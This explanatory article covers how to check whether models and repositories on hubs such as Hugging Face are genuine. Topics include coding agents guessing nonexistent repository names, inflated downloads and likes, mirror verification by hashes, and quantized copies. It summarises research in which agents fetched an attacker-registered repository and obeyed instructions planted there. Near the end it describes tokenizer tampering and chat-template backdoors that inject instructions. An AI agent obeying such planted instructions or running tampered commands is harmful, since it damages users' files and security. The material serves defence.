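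The likely reason is that the models had seen the old projects many times in their training data, while most of the new ones appeared after that data ended. For example, the project vibe-kanban belongs to the account bloopai, but GPT-5.2 gave the owner as "vibe-kanban" in all 100 answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave "anthropics", its own developer's account, in all 100. Repeating the project's name as the owner's was a common error in models from all three companies.

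In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the account named in the address didn't exist, so anyone, including an attacker, could have registered it. Many other invented addresses used the name of a real account that had nothing to do with the project, which an attacker couldn't register because it was already taken. Others contained a placeholder such as "username".

To test whether complete coding assistants would make the same mistake, the researchers registered one such name for a project called librepods. Six assistants fetched the researchers' repository instead of the real one in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts. They also carried out the instructions planted there in 20% to 65% of attempts, depending on the assistant and the test.

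The rates were similar for add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw. With one model and 14 add-ons, 127 of 140 requests led to a name that nobody had registered. Here, though, the errors occurred because the assistant dropped a word from the add-on's name or turned its displayed title into an address that didn't exist.

These rates are much higher than those for ordinary software packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that 2026 models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. The two results are compatible because Spira and colleagues deliberately chose projects too new for the models to know. The package study also found that people had registered some of the invented names, and that at least one of those packages contained malware.

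Spira and colleagues measured the effect of one defense, searching the web before the download. They ran the coding assistant Cursor CLI 1,500 times on recent projects, and it produced a usable address in 1,381 runs. When the assistant searched first, 93.4% of the addresses were right, whereas 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. The assistant decided when to search, so something other than the search could explain the gap, but the gap's size makes that unlikely.

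The difficulty is getting the agent to search. In one comparison within Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and never gave a wrong address, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and gave a wrong one about 70% of the time. The wording of the request also affected the models differently. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when told to "clone" a project and in 2% when asked to print the command for doing so, while Sonnet searched more often when asked for the command. Users therefore can't rely on any one phrase with every assistant. Newer models have replaced most of these and may know the ten projects, but they can't have learned about a project that appeared after their training.

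The researchers did not test the other defenses they propose. Agent developers could build the search into the download tool, so that the model can't skip it. Hubs could reserve names that models are likely to invent, and ClawHub replied that it was considering this. GitHub replied that the report didn't describe a security risk in its service, because people are supposed to be able to create repositories under available names.

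The researchers also suggest that hubs forbid two accounts from using the same repository name. On Hugging Face, this rule would have blocked Open-OSS/privacy-filter. But it would also block legitimate copies that keep the original name, and an attacker could get around it by adding a hyphen.

Users can avoid the problem by giving the agent the complete address, such as openai/privacy-filter, copied from the developer's own link, so that the agent doesn't have to guess. Asking it to search is less reliable. For one project in the study, Gemini 3 Flash searched in every run and still gave a wrong address in 55% of them, because other projects had similar names. A search can also lead to an imitation. On May 7, an agent that looked for Privacy Filter among the trending models on Hugging Face could have found the fake at the top of the list.

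## What account age, downloads and likes show

People who find a model through search or the trending list often judge it by the numbers on its page. Hugging Face shows downloads, likes and commit history there, and software can read more details through its programming interface. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* lists the available fields, including the repository's creation date, its downloads over the last 30 days and since creation, its likes and a trending score.

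None of these figures identifies the publisher. At best they make an honest or a malicious explanation more likely, and they do that only if they are hard to fake:

| Figure | Where it comes from | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Repository creation date | the hub's own records | creating the repository early and waiting |
| Commit dates | often the uploader's computer | changing a setting |
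| Downloads | the hub's count of file requests | a script that repeats a request |
| Likes and followers | clicks from logged-in accounts | controlling or renting many accounts |
| Trending rank | mainly recent likes | many likes within a week |
| Other uploads | the account's owner | copying other people's models |
| Discussion threads | anyone with an account | writing believable comments |

### Creation dates and commit dates

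On March 2, 2022, Hugging Face began storing each repository's creation date. It sets this date itself, so an uploader can't choose an earlier one. Repositories that already existed all show 23:29:04 UTC on that day as their creation time, but they may be older than that.

Commit dates are much weaker evidence of a repository's age than its creation date. Git normally takes the date from the computer of the person making the commit, who can set a different one. People can also upload a project with its existing history, as honest developers often do when moving between sites, so a repository created last week may show commits from 2023. If the two dates disagree, the creation date shows how long the repository has been on the hub. The interface also returns a "last modified" date, which Hugging Face defines as the date of the last commit, so it may be no more reliable than other commit dates.

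A repository's creation date does not show how old its files are, because the owner can replace every file without changing the date. The oldest repository with a given name is also not always the original, because an attacker can use the name before the developer does, as the uploader of the fake DeepSeek-R2 did.

The interface's record for a model doesn't include the account's age. A user can estimate it from the creation date of the account's oldest repository. The account is normally at least that old, unless somebody moved the repository from another account. It may be much older, since many people download models for years before they upload one.

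### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts downloads by counting requests for certain "query files", by default config.json and a few similar settings files. A large model may consist of dozens of files, so counting every file would exaggerate the number of downloads. Some software libraries have their own rules. For example, every GGUF file counts, so a user who copies a whole repository with ten GGUF versions of a model adds ten downloads. A reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* described the same basic rule in June 2026.

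The hub counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which return only details such as its size. A HEAD request for config.json therefore adds a download even though the sender has received no part of the model. A GET request for the file also transfers little data. The config.json file in OpenAI's Privacy Filter is about 3 kB, so fetching it 244,000 times, the number of downloads the fake version reached, would transfer about 730 MB, roughly a quarter of the size of the real model's weights.

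Hugging Face may remove some of this traffic from its totals. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post by yjernite for Hugging Face's research-data group, lists the treatment of spam among the choices that affect the count, along with caches and VPNs. The published counting rule doesn't specify what the hub filters out.

Honest use also inflates download counts. A company's automated tests may request the same model hundreds of times a day, and Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the figures are not deduplicated by user. When Yuriks asked in *300mln downloads?!* whether a total of over 300 million was realistic, Hugging Face replied that counting each internet address once would reduce it to about 17 million. Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly, treating everything that one address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download,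 according to its *Datasets Download Stats*.

Even the all-time total can fall. The user who started the June 2026 thread recorded 19.7 million downloads for Qwen3.5-4B on June 8 and 18.0 million on June 13. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4% of its total over the same five days. Hugging Face staff called this a known issue that they were working on. Hugging Face also warns researchers that download counts are less reliable for fine rankings and absolute comparisons. That warning applies to a user choosing between two repositories with the same model name, since the copy may have the higher count.

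### Likes and the trending list

Likes are harder to fake than downloads because each one needs a separate account, but they measure use less closely. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) points out that people may like a model for its documentation or novelty, and they can like it without running it.

The trending list depends heavily on likes. Hugging Face employee Sylvain Lesage keeps a daily record of the top 20 repositories. According to its documentation, the list reflects likes from the last week, and some users might be tempted to generate fake ones. The exact formula doesn't seem to be public. The only answer in the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?* was that it was "probably not publicized".

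A one-week window helps people find new models, but it also means an attacker needs only a short burst of likes to rank highly. The fake Privacy Filter reached first place with 667 likes. An attacker can also use the accounts that gave the likes to inflate follower counts.

Having few likes is normal. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected data on every public model on Hugging Face in February 2026. Of the 967,002 models that were at least 300 MiB and about six months old, only 66,909 had two or more likes. A user who avoided models with fewer than two likes would rule out 93% of this group, including many legitimate models.

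Wu and colleagues then compared the most popular tenth of the 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. The popular models had longer model cards (a median of 451 words against 234, when ranked by downloads), more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. Given one model picked at random from each group, a program that combined 26 such features ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time with popularity measured by downloads, and 85% with it measured by likes.

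The researchers wanted to help developers attract users, and they didn't test whether popular models were more likely to be genuine. Most of the features they found are easy to copy. The fake Privacy Filter used OpenAI's model card, so it had that card's length, formatting and links. Downloads and likes agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so having many downloads and few likes doesn't alone make a model suspicious. Compressed models often have this pattern, perhaps because people use them without thinking of them as separate work.

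### Bought stars on GitHub

The best evidence on fake popularity comes from GitHub, where users give projects stars instead of likes. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched five and a half years of GitHub activity for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single project, did almost nothing else and then disappeared. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects, with at least half of the group starring each project within 30 days.

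He and colleagues found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub, and 18,617 repositories that had probably benefited from a campaign. At the peak, in July 2024, such repositories made up 16.66% of all those that received 50 or more stars that month. Some of the suspects may be innocent, since the method detects unusual behavior, not payment. But 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample, so the method was clearly finding repositories that GitHub or their owners wanted removed. Judging by their names, most of the deleted repositories offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers think these were probably malware.

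Seven sellers that the researchers found through Google charged between $0.10 and $1.62 per GitHub star. There seems to be no similar survey of prices for Hugging Face likes, but at the lowest GitHub price, the fake Privacy Filter's 667 likes would have cost about $67.

Whether fake popularity persuades anyone is less clear. Shen, Sood and Weitzel tested this in 2023 with newly listed Python packages (*Social Proof is in the Pudding*, 2026). They bought 50 stars each for 25 packages and asked people they knew to star those and 75 others. The typical package had started with no stars. Through October, they found no detectable difference in downloads between these packages and 522 they had left alone. They also wrote a script that downloaded 4,823 packages 100 times each. Four months later, the typical one of these was only 72 to 75 downloads ahead of the typical untreated package, so the fake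 downloads had not attracted real ones.

This is mildly reassuring about the number itself. But Shen and colleagues deliberately kept their campaign too small to put a package on GitHub's trending page, whereas the fake Privacy Filter got most of its visibility from being at the top of such a list. People may ignore a like count and still click on the first result. The researchers also warn that AI agents that choose packages with little human oversight may be easier to influence.

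GitHub's trending page seems fairly resistant to fake stars. He et al. found that only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with suspected fake stars had appeared on the page, although their records of it covered just five programming languages. Nobody appears to have made the same measurement for Hugging Face, and one fake reaching first place there doesn't show how often fakes do so.

A user who doubts a model's likes can check which accounts gave them. All the GitHub stars that Shen and colleagues bought came from accounts about three weeks old, and most of those stars later vanished, probably because GitHub removed them. It is a bad sign if all the accounts that liked a model joined in the same month. Older accounts are only weak evidence that likes are real, because He and colleagues found that groups of accounts acting together had often been active for as long as ordinary users. About 15%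 of the accounts in fake campaigns also looked fairly realistic, with projects and code of their own.

Discussions may be more informative. Accounts and repositories in the star campaigns rarely had comments, bug reports or proposed code changes, which He and colleagues consider much harder to fake. One malicious repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, also had a thread warning that it contained malware. Reading the threads before downloading makes sense, but an empty page is normal for a new model. Friendly comments are weaker evidence than they were in 2024 because AI can now write hundreds of them in minutes.

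### How much a new account should count

A new account is a warning sign, but most new accounts are harmless. A calculation with invented figures shows how both can be true. Suppose a hub has two million repositories, and 1 in 2,000 is malicious. Suppose also that accounts less than a month old uploaded 90% of the malicious repositories and 15% of the harmless ones.

Before looking at the account, the odds are 1 malicious repository to 1,999 harmless ones. New accounts are 6 times as common among malicious repositories as among harmless ones (90% versus 15%), so finding a new account raises the odds to 6 to 1,999, or about 1 in 330.

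Now suppose the repository also has an unexplained copy of a famous model's card, and that this is 900 times as likely in a malicious repository as in a harmless one. In the table, 45% of malicious repositories and 0.05% of harmless ones have such a copy:

| Repositories (invented figures) | Malicious | Harmless | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,999,000 | 1 to 1,999 |
| From an account under a month old | 900 | 299,850 | 1 to 333 |
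| From a new account, with an unexplained copied card | 405 | 150 | 2.7 to 1 |

The two signs together raise the chance of malice to about 73%, and almost all of the increase comes from the copied card. The result also depends on the share of all repositories that are malicious, which nobody knows. If that share were only 1 in 20,000, the same signs would give a chance of about 20%.

A rule against all new accounts would block 333 harmless repositories for each malicious one. A sensible user would treat a new account as a reason to look for the developer's own link or read the file list, not as proof of malice, and these checks do little harm to honest newcomers. Newcomers can help by writing their own model cards or, if they reuse someone else's text, by saying so at the top and linking to the original.

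Multiplying by 6 and then by 900 is correct only if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that harmless new accounts copy cards as often as harmless old ones, and malicious new accounts as often as malicious old ones. The first assumption is doubtful, because beginners often learn by duplicating a well-known model. If harmless new accounts copied cards at three times the overall harmless rate, the last row would contain 450 harmless repositories instead of 150. The odds that the repository is malicious would then fall to 0.9 to 1, making it slightly more likely to be harmless.

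Dependence among the malicious repositories would matter much less here. Even if all 450 malicious repositories with copied cards came from new accounts, rather than 405 of them, the odds would rise only to 3 to 1.

Many of the other figures on a page depend strongly on the account's age. A new account usually has few followers, uploads and likes simply because it is new. Someone who treated its age and each of these figures as separate warnings would be counting the same fact four times, and would suspect nearly every newcomer.

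### When an old account is the dangerous one

An account's age is not enough reason to trust it. In the invented example, accounts more than a month old hold 100 malicious repositories and about 1.7 million harmless ones. A repository from an older account therefore has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being malicious, so age is reassuring on average. But if the repository also has an unexplained copied card, the chance rises to about 1 in 20, which is too high to ignore.

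If users or security tools distrusted accounts less than a month old, an attacker could open twenty accounts and leave them unused for five weeks. Buying an account avoids the wait, and He and colleagues mention a report of GitHub accounts for sale on the dark web. A stolen account is even more useful because it comes with real followers and likes, and perhaps years of legitimate uploads. Someone who re-registers a name its owner has given up may benefit from its reputation in a similar way.

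He et al. found a GitHub repository that looked like an ordinary machine-learning project for its first six months, until a commit added a link to malware. Of the repository's 197 suspected fake stars, 175 were still there more than a year later. Its creation date was accurate, but anyone who relied on it would have trusted the repository more when the malware link was added than when the project was new.

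With an old account, it is more useful to look for a sudden change. For example, an account that has published only small translation models might now offer a famous company's latest release, or the newest commit to an old repository might add a script and instructions to run it. An honest owner might do either, but a user can ask about the change through a channel the owner controls outside the hub, where someone who has stolen only the hub account can't answer.

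## Exact copies and mirrors

A user can compare the files in an account with the developer's. If they all match, it makes little difference who uploaded them or how old or popular the account is. Many people copy models for honest reasons, so a model in a stranger's account isn't suspicious in itself.

### Why honest mirrors exist

Many people can't reach Hugging Face. China had blocked the site by October 2023, when the company confirmed the access problems, as Matsakis (2023) reported in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*. ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* dates the first complaint to May 8 of that year and the start of the longer outage to September 12 at the latest. A later forum thread, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, describes the main site as still blocked. Volunteers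 and companies responded by running mirrors of the whole hub. Several software projects recommend HF-Mirror, whose operators call it a public-interest project for AI developers in China.

Some organizations keep local copies of models so their users don't each have to download them. UMass Unity's *Pythia* describes a computing cluster that stores eight of EleutherAI's Pythia language models in a shared folder for its researchers. Companies often put a similar cache between their staff and the public hubs.

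Some people copy a model to preserve it. After RunwayML took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator from 2022, others re-uploaded the files under their own accounts. People also copy gated models, which users must ask the developer for access to, so that others can skip the request. The license may forbid this. Sometimes uploaders want copies of their own models. Wang, in *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*, wanted the same models to appear under both a personal account and an organization's without breaking existing links.

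### Types of mirror

The address of a copy shows some of what the user needs to know about it:

| Type of copy | Example | What differs from the original address | Who controls the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror of a whole hub | HF-Mirror | only the domain | the mirror's operator |
| Developer's second official home | Qwen's account on ModelScope | the hub | the developer |
| One-click duplicate | your-username/bloom-560m, from bigscience/bloom-560m | the account | whoever duplicated it |
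| Manual re-upload | Comfy-Org/stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive | the account and often the model's name | the uploader |

Whole-hub mirrors are the easiest to use without noticing. Sufy CDN's *Huggingface 镜像站* explains that Hugging Face's Python tools read a setting called `HF_ENDPOINT` to decide which domain to download from. A user who sets it to hf-mirror.com can keep running the same code. The model's name is still openai/privacy-filter, so even a careful check of the namespace won't reveal that the files came from the mirror. HF-Mirror suggests saving the setting in a startup file, so it can remain active after the user has forgotten it.

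Some programs choose a mirror automatically. The chemistry software described in Uni-Mol's *Weights* tries Hugging Face first and, if that fails and the user hasn't set an endpoint, retries with hf-mirror.com. Xinference switches to ModelScope when the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, according to its *Download Sources* page. The command `hf env` prints the endpoint that Hugging Face's own tools are using, but it may not reveal a fallback built into another program.

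Downloaded model files don't show which site they came from. A copy of Privacy Filter from a mirror goes into a folder called models--openai--privacy-filter, just as one from Hugging Face does. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, points out that an installed software package normally carries no proof of which site distributed it either, and that an attacker can run a site that imitates a legitimate one.

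A repository on a second site counts as official only if the developer links to it, as Qwen does with its ModelScope account. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is also on ModelScope, but under the account openai-mirror. Yunxz (2025), a user, recommends downloading it from there in *Best Practices for Evaluating GPT-OSS Models*, but neither this recommendation nor the account's name shows that OpenAI controls the files.

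### What copying does to a repository's history

Hugging Face users can duplicate a repository from a menu. According to Hugging Face's *Next Steps*, this is nearly instant, and the duplicate keeps the original's name under the new account by default. For models, the hub squashes the history into a single commit. Users cannot duplicate gated repositories or those whose authors have turned the function off. If a copy of a gated model appears in another account, someone therefore probably downloaded and re-uploaded it manually, and could have edited the files before uploading them, though the copy may also have been made before the model was gated.

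Downloading a model and uploading it to a new repository also loses the commit history, but a manual Git fork keeps it. To make one, the copier creates an empty repository, fetches the original's commits, replaces the new repository's contents with them and pushes the result to the hub. The new repository then shows the developer's commits, with their original authors, messages and dates, although the developer has never touched it.

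A mirror can keep the original repository's commit history even when it is a copy of a copy. The Chinese site onethingai hosts a mirror of ModelScope's openai-mirror copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The commit shown in onethingai's *Update chat_template.jinja* still has the number of the proposed change, 94, and credits a co-author with a Hugging Face address. A long history with familiar names is therefore no evidence that a repository is the original. The creation date that Hugging Face records is better evidence, because a fork gets a new one.

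A copied commit history helps in checking the copy. *The penumbra of open source* (2021), a study of code hosted outside the big platforms, searched for duplicates by looking up each repository's first and latest commit hashes elsewhere. If only the first hash was found, the two repositories had a common origin but had since diverged. The same test works for models, except that finding no match doesn't rule out a copy, because a duplicate with a squashed history has none of the original's commit hashes.

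If the latest commit hashes match, the two repositories have the same files at that commit, barring a deliberate attack on Git's older hash function. But a dishonest site can display a false hash. Fetching the repository with Git guards against this by recomputing the hashes. The weights need a separate check because the commit covers only their pointer files.

### Comparing the files

The direct test works for any copy that is meant to be exact, whatever happened to its history:

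1. Find the official repository through the developer's own link, and note the full hash of the commit to compare with.
2. Get the list of files at that commit, including those in subfolders. The hub shows a SHA-256 hash for each large file. It normally has none for small files such as config.json, so download those from the official repository and compute their hashes.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of every file in the copy, before loading or running anything. Linux has the command `sha256sum` for this, macOS has `shasum -a 256` and Windows has `Get-FileHash`.
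4. Match the two lists by file name. Look for files with different hashes, files missing from the copy and files that exist only in the copy.

Hugging Face's command-line tool can do most of this:

`hf cache verify openai/privacy-filter --revision COMMIT --local-dir FOLDER --fail-on-missing-files --fail-on-extra-files`

The user replaces COMMIT with the official commit hash and FOLDER with the location of the copy. The command must name the official repository, even though the files came from elsewhere. The tool fetches the official file list, looks for missing and extra files, and then compares hashes. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, missing and extra files only produce warnings unless the user adds the last two options. That default suits someone who deliberately downloaded only part of a repository, but a script that checks only whether the command succeeded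 could miss an added file.

Third-party tools may check less. The tool documented in hf_fetch_model's *cache.rs* compares SHA-256 hashes with the hub's records for large files. A check that relies only on those records can't cover small files.

Here is an example with invented hashes, each cut to seven characters. A user has downloaded a 2.8 GB model from a mirror:

| File | Official repository | Mirror | Result |
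|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 9c41e7a | 9c41e7a | same |
| tokenizer.json | 51b0d3f | 51b0d3f | same |
| README.md | 07c3b5e | 07c3b5e | same |
| config.json | e27a90c | 4fd8126 | different |
| modeling_fast.py | not present | b86e1f4 | added |

The mirror isn't an exact copy, although its weights are genuine and, if config.json and the script are a few kilobytes each, more than 99.999% of the download matches. The user compares the two versions of config.json and finds an extra setting in the mirror's, `auto_map`, which names modeling_fast.py as the code that defines the network. Anyone who loads this folder with `trust_remote_code=True` will run the mirror's script. A user who checked only the weights, which most people think of as "the model", would miss this change.

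A different config.json alone doesn't prove tampering, because the mirror may have copied an earlier version. The user can check this in the official repository's history. If no official commit has ever contained modeling_fast.py, the script came from someone else. Because the weights match, the user can keep the 2.8 GB and put them in a clean folder with the small files from the official repository. This is a sensible way to use any mirror when the official site is slow but still available, since nearly all the time saved is on the weights.

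### Where the expected hashes come from

Comparing hashes can't rule out tampering if the mirror supplies both the files and the expected hashes. For example, *verify download* in Llama Stack, a toolkit for Meta's Llama models, reads the expected hashes from checklist.chk, a file in the model's folder. This catches incomplete downloads, but whoever supplied the folder could change a file and write its new hash into the checklist.

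If `HF_ENDPOINT` still points to a mirror, `hf cache verify` gets the reference hashes from that mirror, and a dishonest operator can supply hashes that match altered files. The user should first run `hf env` to check that the endpoint is huggingface.co.

A model card isn't independent evidence that a file matches the original. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes one of its files as "the exact original hash-identical model" and another as a conversion to a smaller number format with a header added. This description is careful and probably honest. But ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, a copy of the archive in another account, opens with the same text, and anyone who copies a card also copies its claim about matching hashes, whether or not the files are the same.

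### When the original is gated, deleted or out of reach

For a gated model, the simplest solution is to request access or to ask someone who already has access for the hashes. A person who can't reach Hugging Face can also ask a colleague in another country. Even if the model is hundreds of gigabytes, its few dozen hashes fit in an email. They should come from someone the user knows, because a stranger who supplies both the mirror and the hashes could have computed the hashes from altered files.

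A copy is harder to check when the original has been deleted. The best source for the official hash may then be somebody's old download, because Hugging Face's cache names large files after the hashes that the hub reported.

Jiang and colleagues made a larger record on August 15 and 16, 2022, when they copied the histories of the 63,182 repositories in their study. The collection is about 20 GB compressed, or some 300 kB per model, so it can't include most of the weights, but it should include the pointer files with their hashes. It is a good reference for models released before those dates, but not for later ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out that October.

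A saved copy of a repository page may not show the owner's official version. One saved page for RunwayML's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* has 16 commits, and the newest is called "Rename README.md to Russia". The page shows refs/pr/17, a proposed change that RunwayML may not have accepted. A folder listing like this also lacks the SHA-256 hashes of the weights, which are on the pages of the individual files.

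Some scientific papers record which version of a model they used. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) lists the repository, commit and download date for 15 models. Most were third-party conversions, whose files differ from the developer's by design, so for these the list identifies the converter's files. It gives only the first seven characters of each commit hash. These allow 16⁷, or about 268 million, combinations, which is plenty to identify one commit in a repository nobody has tampered with, but a forger could use a computer to try variations of a commit until its hash starts with the same seven characters.

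If none of these records exists, a user can compare several old copies. A match is reassuring only if the copies are independent. The gpt-oss-20b files on onethingai come from openai-mirror, so they would match openai-mirror even if its files had been tampered with before they were copied. A list of hashes signed by the developer would avoid most of these difficulties, because users can check the signature wherever the files are hosted.

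### Honest copies that don't match

A copy can also fail to match because the developer changed the original. EleutherAI trained Pythia models on two versions of the same text collection, one with duplicate documents removed. According to the notes on the site Pythia Paths, until late February 2026 the repositories pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the version without duplicates. EleutherAI then moved those models to new names ending in "-deduped" and put different models under the old names.

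The UMass cluster's copy of pythia-14m, downloaded in April 2025, would fail the test against today's EleutherAI/pythia-14m, although nobody had tampered with it. It should be compared with the history that is now under pythia-14m-deduped. The third-party repository cosail-knu/pythia-14m could also be compared with the wrong model. Its name suggests one official model, but its card, cosail-knu's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, has the same text as EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, including the line "Developed by: EleutherAI". The card's sample code loads EleutherAI's repository, so anyone who runs it gets the official files and learns nothing about the copy. When a copy fails, it makes sense to compare it with the official commits from around the date it was made, under the model's old and new names, before suspecting an attack.

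Official files can also be wrong. EleutherAI published the Pythia models at 154 stages of training so that researchers could study how they learn. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) required the hashes of different stages to differ, and the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this check because files labeled as different stages contained identical weights. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026) traced the fault through five generations of repositories and found some corruption in the latest three. The files had loaded normally and had plausible sizes. A perfect mirror of that repository would have matched the original and been just as useless for the research. EleutherAI has since begun fixing the files.

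### Re-uploads under neutral names

Some uploaders give meaningless names to files that people would otherwise recognize. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models made to reproduce the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment processors. Users had used many of these models to make sexual images of women without their consent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model".

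A search of Hugging Face for the people's names found nothing, and the pages didn't show what the models were for. But Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had recorded the deleted models' names, old addresses and SHA-256 hashes. With their list and an index the re-uploaders had built for themselves, 404 Media's reporter could connect the anonymous files to the models Civitai had removed.

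Hashes are good for this because renaming a file doesn't change them, and a hub could compare every upload with such a list automatically. But the method works mainly on people who don't try to avoid it, because changing a single byte, for instance in a file's descriptive header, produces a new hash without affecting the images.

Without a recorded hash, the hub's own information often doesn't help trace a model's origin. *modelDNA* (2026) notes that the field for naming a model's parent, the model it came from, is optional and that Hugging Face doesn't verify it. It cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

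### What a mirror's operator can still do

A copy that fully matches the official commit is as safe to load as the original. With an unknown new upload, the user has to rely on circumstantial signs, such as the account's age and the file list. A fully matching copy from a stranger's week-old account is safer than files from a five-year-old account if nobody can compare those files with an original.

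The match covers only the files that the user checked. The mirror's operator can replace the files the next day or serve different ones to different visitors, so each download needs its own comparison, even if someone else's matched. Keeping the checked folder and loading the model from it avoids the problem.

A mirror's operator can also serve an old version, either deliberately or because the mirror has stopped updating. For example, change #94 to gpt-oss-20b edited the model card and moved a blank line in the chat template but left the weights alone. A mirror that missed it would still exactly match an earlier official commit. That change was minor, but the next one might fix a security problem, so it is worth checking whether the matching commit is also the latest.

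A mirror's operator can record each visitor's internet address and which models they download, and may also receive their login token. Hugging Face's tools use the token saved on the user's machine by default, so when `HF_ENDPOINT` is set to a mirror, they can send the token there. Anyone who has the token can act as the user, and can upload models under the user's name if it has write permission. Before using a mirror, it is safer to log out or set `HF_HUB_DISABLE_IMPLICIT_TOKEN`, which stops the tools from sending the token automatically. Gated models do require a token, but using a separate read-only one limits the damage.

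## Compressed and converted copies

A faithful mirror matches the original byte for byte, but many of the most convenient downloads can't, because somebody has compressed the model. Qwen3.8-27B takes up 54.66 GB at full precision, which is too much for most home computers. The uploader bartowski offers 26 smaller versions in *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, from 29.12 GB down to 9.39 GB, and recommends one of 17.77 GB to people who don't know which to choose. The repository had 55,094 downloads in a month. Each version is a single GGUF file, so a local program needs only one download.

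### How rounding changes the weights

The compression is called quantization, and it means storing each weight with fewer bits. The original uses 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so the conversion software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and stores each weight as a whole number of steps of that size. To run the model, a program multiplies the codes by the scale. Here are four invented weights, rounded with two slightly different scales:

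| Original weight | Code at scale 0.020 | Restored weight | Code at scale 0.019 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0731 | 4 | 0.080 | 4 | 0.076 |
| −0.0418 | −2 | −0.040 | −2 | −0.038 |
| 0.1187 | 6 | 0.120 | 6 | 0.114 |
| 0.0491 | 2 | 0.040 | 3 | 0.057 |

None of the restored weights equals the original, so the compressed file's hash can't match the developer's. Two untampered conversions can also differ. Here, a scale of 0.019 gives a smaller total squared error than 0.020, so software that treats all weights equally would choose 0.019. But many converters first run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, and save the result in a file called an importance matrix, or imatrix. If the third weight counts ten times as much as the others, 0.020 is the better choice.

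A version's name leaves out some of these choices. Patodiya (2026) explains in *Broken on Arrival* that a label such as Q4_K_M stands for a mix of formats in different parts of the model. Judging by its size, bartowski's Q4_K_M file averages about 5.2 bits per weight, rather than the 4 in its name.

### What the "base model" field is worth

The page of a converted copy usually names the original. Bartowski's lists Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B under "Base model", with a link. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader enters this name in the `base_model` line of the model card. The hub infers whether the new model is a quantized version, a fine-tune or something else, but the uploader can set that too. Visitors can also use the field to find models derived from a particular original. An attacker can therefore enter Qwen's repository there, without Qwen's involvement, so that the page links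 to Qwen and Qwen's users can find it.

The field is still useful because it names the original to compare the file with. A blank field is too common to be suspicious. A model's creators may also have reasons to hide its parent. *modelDNA* mentions Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

Finding the same file under several names doesn't help much either. Patodiya found that a compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 in Ollama's library was byte-identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names, and had the same weights as a third. A user who compared these four files might mistake copies from one source for four independent sources.

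### The chat template and the tokenizer

Quantization rounds the weights but doesn't require changing the text in the file. The vocabulary and chat template should therefore still match the developer's, and a user can compare them even when the weights can't match.

This comparison matters because small changes to the text can do a lot of harm. The tokenizer contains a long list of numbered text fragments, which it uses to turn the numbers the model produces back into text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), published by HiddenLayer, shows what happens when an attacker replaces a single fragment. In one test with the model Phi-4, a user asked for a list of the files in a folder. The model produced the right command, but the altered tokenizer turned it into one that deletes a file where programmers often keep passwords. In another test, every web address the model wrote led through the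 attacker's server. A third change added a hidden second command whenever the model used a tool.

None of the three tests changed the weights. The method works on models in the safetensors, GGUF and ONNX formats. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models fine-tuned from the altered copy also carry the change. These were demonstrations, and Divyanshu doesn't report any real victims. The danger is greatest for AI agents that run commands by themselves, since a person reading a chat might notice the strange text.

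Tokenizers are fairly easy to check because, as NVIDIA points out, they are plain text and usually stay the same when people retrain a model. But common loading software doesn't enforce a one-to-one match between text fragments and numbers, so loading normally is little evidence that a tokenizer is unaltered. In a GGUF file, the list of fragments is in the `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` metadata field, and a short script can compare it with the tokenizer.json file in the developer's repository.

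The chat template is in the same metadata. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that programs load it automatically and that changing it takes only ordinary file-editing tools. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack in which an altered template adds the attacker's instruction to the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts that tells it how to behave.

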